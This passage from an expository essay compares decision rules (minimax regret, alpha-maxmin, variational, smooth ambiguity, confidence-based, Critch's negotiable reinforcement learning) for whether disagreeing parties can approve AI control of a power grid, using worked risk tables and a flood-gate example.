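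This is a good argument for a group that decides many equally important questions. It is weaker for a safety limit because, under responsiveness, approving a policy that a party fears is no worse than rejecting one that it wants.

Supermajorities and equal-weight averages also depend on who counts as a separate party. If the residents formed two associations with the same model, the average risk of the coin flip would rise from 1.07% to 1.15%. The coin flip would pass in only two of the four models, short of two thirds. The split wouldn't change the result under the unanimity rule, because a second copy of a model adds no new requirement.

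### Minimising the largest regret

A policy's *regret* in a model is the difference between its risk and the lowest risk that any available policy has in that model. *Minimax regret* chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

min over π of max over i of [φ(π, mᵢ) − min over π′ of φ(π′, mᵢ)].

Steimle et al. credit Ahmed and co-authors (2017) with applying this rule to MDPs with several models. For the grid, P is the best policy in the operator's model, Q in the regulator's and N in the residents'. The regrets, in percentage points, are:

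| Policy | Operator's model | Regulator's model | Residents' model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Q | 1.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Coin flip | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| N | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The rule selects the coin flip, which has a largest regret of 0.7 points, lower than any other mixture's. The coin flip gives the residents a risk of 1.4%, half a point more than under N.

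Under this rule, a group gains nothing by raising all its estimates equally. If the residents added five percentage points to each of theirs, their regrets would stay the same, whereas under maxmin they would decide the outcome alone. They can still gain by exaggerating the differences between their estimates. If they put AI control above 1.9% and left N at 0.9%, N would beat the coin flip.

A party can also change the result by proposing a policy that nobody else would accept. Suppose the residents propose a fourth policy with a risk of 0.1% in their own model and 5% in the other two. Its largest regret is 4.8 points, so it loses, but it reduces the lowest available risk in the residents' model to 0.1%. The coin flip's largest regret then rises to 1.3 points while N's remains 1.0, so N beats the coin flip. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree in advance on which policies count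 as available.

Minimax regret also doesn't depend on the parties' risk limit. It would select the coin flip whether they tolerated a risk of 1% or 0.1%, so the rule can be used to select a policy but gives no reason to call that policy safe.

### Weighing the best case against the worst

The α-maxmin rule that Frick and colleagues study, when applied to risks, gives the highest estimate a weight of α and the lowest a weight of 1 − α. With α = 1/2, P scores ½ × 1.6% + ½ × 0.2% = 0.9%, and so does Q. N scores 1.05% and the coin flip 1.15%. The rule therefore approves P and Q and rejects the coin flip. Yet two of the three parties consider P unsafe, and two consider Q unsafe. The regulator's risk estimate is highest under P, at 1.6%, and the operator's is highest under Q. The residents' estimate is 1.4% under both.

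This happens because the rule rewards disagreement. Half of P's score comes from its one very low estimate. The coin flip loses that benefit because the operator's and the regulator's estimates for it are both 0.9%. Hedging therefore counts against a policy under this rule, although it helps under maxmin.

The results depend on α. P passes if α is at most 4/7 (about 57%), and N ranks above P when α exceeds 7/11 (about 64%). The parties could not determine α from evidence about the grid, because it expresses an attitude rather than a probability.

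The rule can also let the most optimistic party get a policy approved over other parties' objections. With α = 1/2, a party that puts a policy's risk near zero can do this as long as nobody else puts the risk above 2%. If the company developing the AI system counts as a party, it would have a strong incentive to submit a model that puts the risk near zero.

### Discounting models without excluding them

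The rules so far either include or exclude each model, or give it a fixed weight in an average. Decision theorists have also developed rules under which an implausible model matters less but can still block a policy that does badly enough in it.

The variational preferences described earlier, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, do this through allowances. If cᵢ is the allowance for party i's model, with at least one allowance equal to zero, a policy passes if

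φ(π, mᵢ) ≤ t + cᵢ for every party i.

The full rule also covers every average of the models, but checking the parties' own models is enough if the allowance for an average is the average of the allowances. For approval, the rule therefore amounts to unanimity with a separate limit for each model. With an allowance of 0.4 points for the residents' model, the coin flip passes.

The residents then lose only 0.4 points of protection. If they later believed that the coin flip carried a 2% risk, their model would block it again, whereas the two-of-three rule would still approve it. They may still ask why their model gets an allowance and the regulator's does not. The parties could tie allowances to evidence, for example 0.1 points for every factor of two by which another model predicts the data better. In the earlier trial of the controller, the fault count favoured the operator's model over the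 residents' by about 40 to 1, which would give the residents' model an allowance of about 0.5 points.

The *smooth ambiguity* model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) is closer to averaging. It puts each expected utility through a curve before taking the average, so that bad results count for more than their weight. In terms of risk, a policy passes if

Σ wᵢ h(φ(π, mᵢ)) ≤ h(t),

where h rises ever more steeply. If h raises the risk to some power, the score is the known risk that would be equally bad. With equal weights, the scores are:

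| Power | P and Q | Coin flip | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 1.067% | 1.067% | 1.100% |
| 2 | 1.233% | 1.092% | 1.109% |
| 3 | 1.317% | 1.119% | 1.117% |
| Very high (approaches the worst case) | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

No option passes at any power. Unlike the plain average, though, the squared version distinguishes the coin flip from P. If the residents' weight were at most 16.5% and the other two parties shared the rest equally, the coin flip would pass, but P and Q would still fail. The parties therefore need to agree on a curve as well as on the weights.

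Under the economist Brian Hill's *confidence-based* rule, the stakes of a decision determine which models count. The decision-maker has a nested family of sets. The smallest holds only the models she trusts most, and each larger set adds models she trusts less. She consults a small set for a minor decision and a large set for a major one. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses a similar structure for planning, in which each nested set corresponds to a different level of statistical confidence.

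Suppose the smallest set contains the operator's and the regulator's models, and the next set adds the residents'. The parties consult the smallest set for a one-week trial in a single district, and the coin flip passes. They consult all three models for a full year across the region, and no policy passes. The residents have no protection in the trial but keep their veto over the full deployment.

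This fits the way many engineers introduce new equipment, but it creates a loophole. A developer could apply for fifty-two consecutive one-week trials without ever having to verify its policy in the residents' model. To close it, the parties would have to measure the stakes cumulatively, counting every week and district already under AI control. They would also have to agree on what is at stake, which again depends on whose model they use. The residents may think even a one-week trial puts a good deal at risk.

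### Shifting priority towards the better predictor

The parties could also settle their disagreement the way people settle a bet. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers parties who jointly build a machine to act for them. Each party has its own utility function and its own model of the environment, and they disagree even though they know each other's models. Critch asks which policies are Pareto-optimal when each party judges them by its own beliefs.

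His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that they will show a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. A robot that gave their interests fixed weights could not offer them this deal, since it would ignore the tint or use it only to break ties.

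The general result describes how a Pareto-optimal policy acts after each history h of observations and actions. For some starting weights wᵢ, the next action a, which may be random, must maximise

Σ wᵢ × Lᵢ(h) × Eᵢ[Uᵢ | h, a].

- Lᵢ(h) is the probability that party i's model gave to the observations in h, given the actions the machine took.
- Eᵢ[Uᵢ | h, a] is the utility that party i should expect by its own model after h and a, if the machine follows the same rule at all later steps.

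The machine uses each party's own beliefs to evaluate outcomes for that party, and multiplies the party's priority by how well its model has predicted observations. A planner computes such a policy by working backwards from the last step.

The proof is short. Because the machine can choose at random among whole policies, a Pareto-optimal policy must maximise a sum of the parties' expected utilities with weights wᵢ, each utility computed under that party's own model. This sum is also the expected utility in an imaginary world where a hidden coin with probabilities wᵢ decides at the start which party's model is true and whose utility function counts. A machine in that world would update its beliefs about the coin by Bayes' rule, which produces the factor Lᵢ(h). Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that the result holds for any number of parties. If all the parties have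 the same beliefs, the factors are equal and the weights never change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

For a two-step example, suppose the three parties can first run a trial in which the AI controller operates alongside the human crew without controlling anything. The year covered by the limit starts after the trial. The trial finds either few faults or many, and neither result changes any model's blackout risks. The parties start with equal weights.

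| | Operator | Regulator | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of few faults | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Weight after few faults | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Weight after many faults | 17% | 17% | 67% |

The calculation starts with the second step. After few faults, AI control has a weighted risk of 0.96% and N has 1.17%, so the machine chooses AI control. After many faults, AI control has 1.23% and N has 1.0%, so it chooses N. At the first step, holding the trial gives an average risk of 0.97%, against 1.07% for the best policy without a trial, so the machine holds the trial.

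If the machine uses the coin flip after few faults, the plan has a risk of

0.8 × 0.9% + 0.2 × 1.2% = 0.96%

in the operator's and the regulator's models, and of

0.2 × 1.4% + 0.8 × 0.9% = 1.0%

in the residents'. The plan passes in every model, so all three parties can approve it before the trial.

Critch's condition does not guarantee this. P, Q and the coin flip have the same weighted risk after few faults, so a machine that satisfied the condition could choose P. The regulator would then estimate the whole plan's risk at 1.52%. Critch recognises that the weights alone may not determine a single compromise. Even a policy that serves one party and ignores all the others is Pareto-optimal, so he also wants each party to do at least as well as it would without an agreement.

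After the trial, one side loses its protection whatever the result. If there are few faults, the residents face a risk they still put at 1.4%, and the machine gives them a ninth of the weight. If there are many, the operator and the regulator are left with N at 1.2%. As with the coin flip, the approval holds only if nobody can withdraw it later. Critch and Russell make the same point about such contracts, which help only if the parties keep to them once their bets have been settled.

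A party can lose all its influence after a single observation, as an experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* by Desai, Critch and Russell shows. An agent moves on a grid that represents a frozen lake. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that a move goes astray with probability 0.2. When every move succeeded, the agent headed for goal 2 at first and turned towards goal 1 only after eight moves, which had shifted the odds in the first party's favour by a factor of about six. When moves could fail, the first one went astray. The first party had believed this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero, and no later observation could restore it. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

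Under a safety case built this way, a party that was overconfident in a small prediction would lose all protection against a large harm. On the grid, small faults would affect the weights most, but a party that predicts those badly may still be right about major blackouts.

On the grid, all parties want to avoid the same blackouts, so Critch's policy is the one an ordinary Bayesian planner would choose starting from the agreed weights. The more serious problem appears when the parties have different interests, as the two towns below the flood gate do. Suppose a small test release will show which way the water runs. East is 90% sure it runs west, and West is 90% sure it runs east. If the gate later opens at high water, the town that receives the water has a 20% risk of a serious flood and the other has a 0.1% risk. If the gate stays shut, each town has a 5% risk.

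The test shows that the water runs west. Starting from equal weights, East's weight is now 90% and West's is 10%. Opening the gate has a weighted risk of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%,

which is below 5%, so the machine opens it. With equal weights the figure would have been about 10%, and the gate would have stayed shut. By this point both towns agree that opening the gate endangers West. The machine gives West less protection because West was wrong about the direction of the water, which is the very mistake that left it exposed. Both towns had accepted this plan beforehand, since each expected the other to receive the water, so their agreement was a case of spurious unanimity.

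Critch's rule therefore seems better suited to dividing benefits, such as the profits from cheaper electricity, than to deciding who stays protected from harm. The parties could combine it with a ceiling that must hold in every party's model after every observation. On the grid, a ceiling of 1.5% would allow the coin flip after few faults and rule out P. Critch also leaves open how to stop parties from misreporting their beliefs to gain priority.

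### The rules side by side

The table applies each rule to the three-party grid, with equal weights where a rule needs them. The last column gives the highest risk a policy could have in one party's model and still be chosen or approved, whatever the other models predict.

| Rule | Choice for the grid | Can it leave no policy to approve? | Can one party block a policy? | Highest risk in one party's model |
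|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | None | Yes | Yes, with any estimate above 1% | 1% |
| Average of the models | None | Yes | Yes, with an estimate above 3% | 3% |
| Two of three models | Coin flip | Yes, though not here | No | No upper limit |
| Minimax regret | Coin flip | No | It can change the choice by exaggerating differences | No upper limit |
| α-maxmin, α = 1/2 | P or Q | Yes | Yes, with an estimate above 2% | 2% |
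| Variational, allowance of 0.4 points for the residents | Coin flip | Yes | Yes, above 1.4% for the residents and 1% for the others | 1.4% for the residents, 1% for the others |
| Smooth ambiguity, squared risks | None | Yes | Yes, with an estimate above 1.73% | 1.73% |
| Confidence-based | Coin flip for a small trial, none for a full year | Yes, especially at high stakes | Only if the stakes bring in its model | 1% in the models consulted, no upper limit in the rest |
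| Critch's shifting priorities | Trial first, then AI control or N | No | No, and its influence shrinks if it predicts badly | No upper limit |
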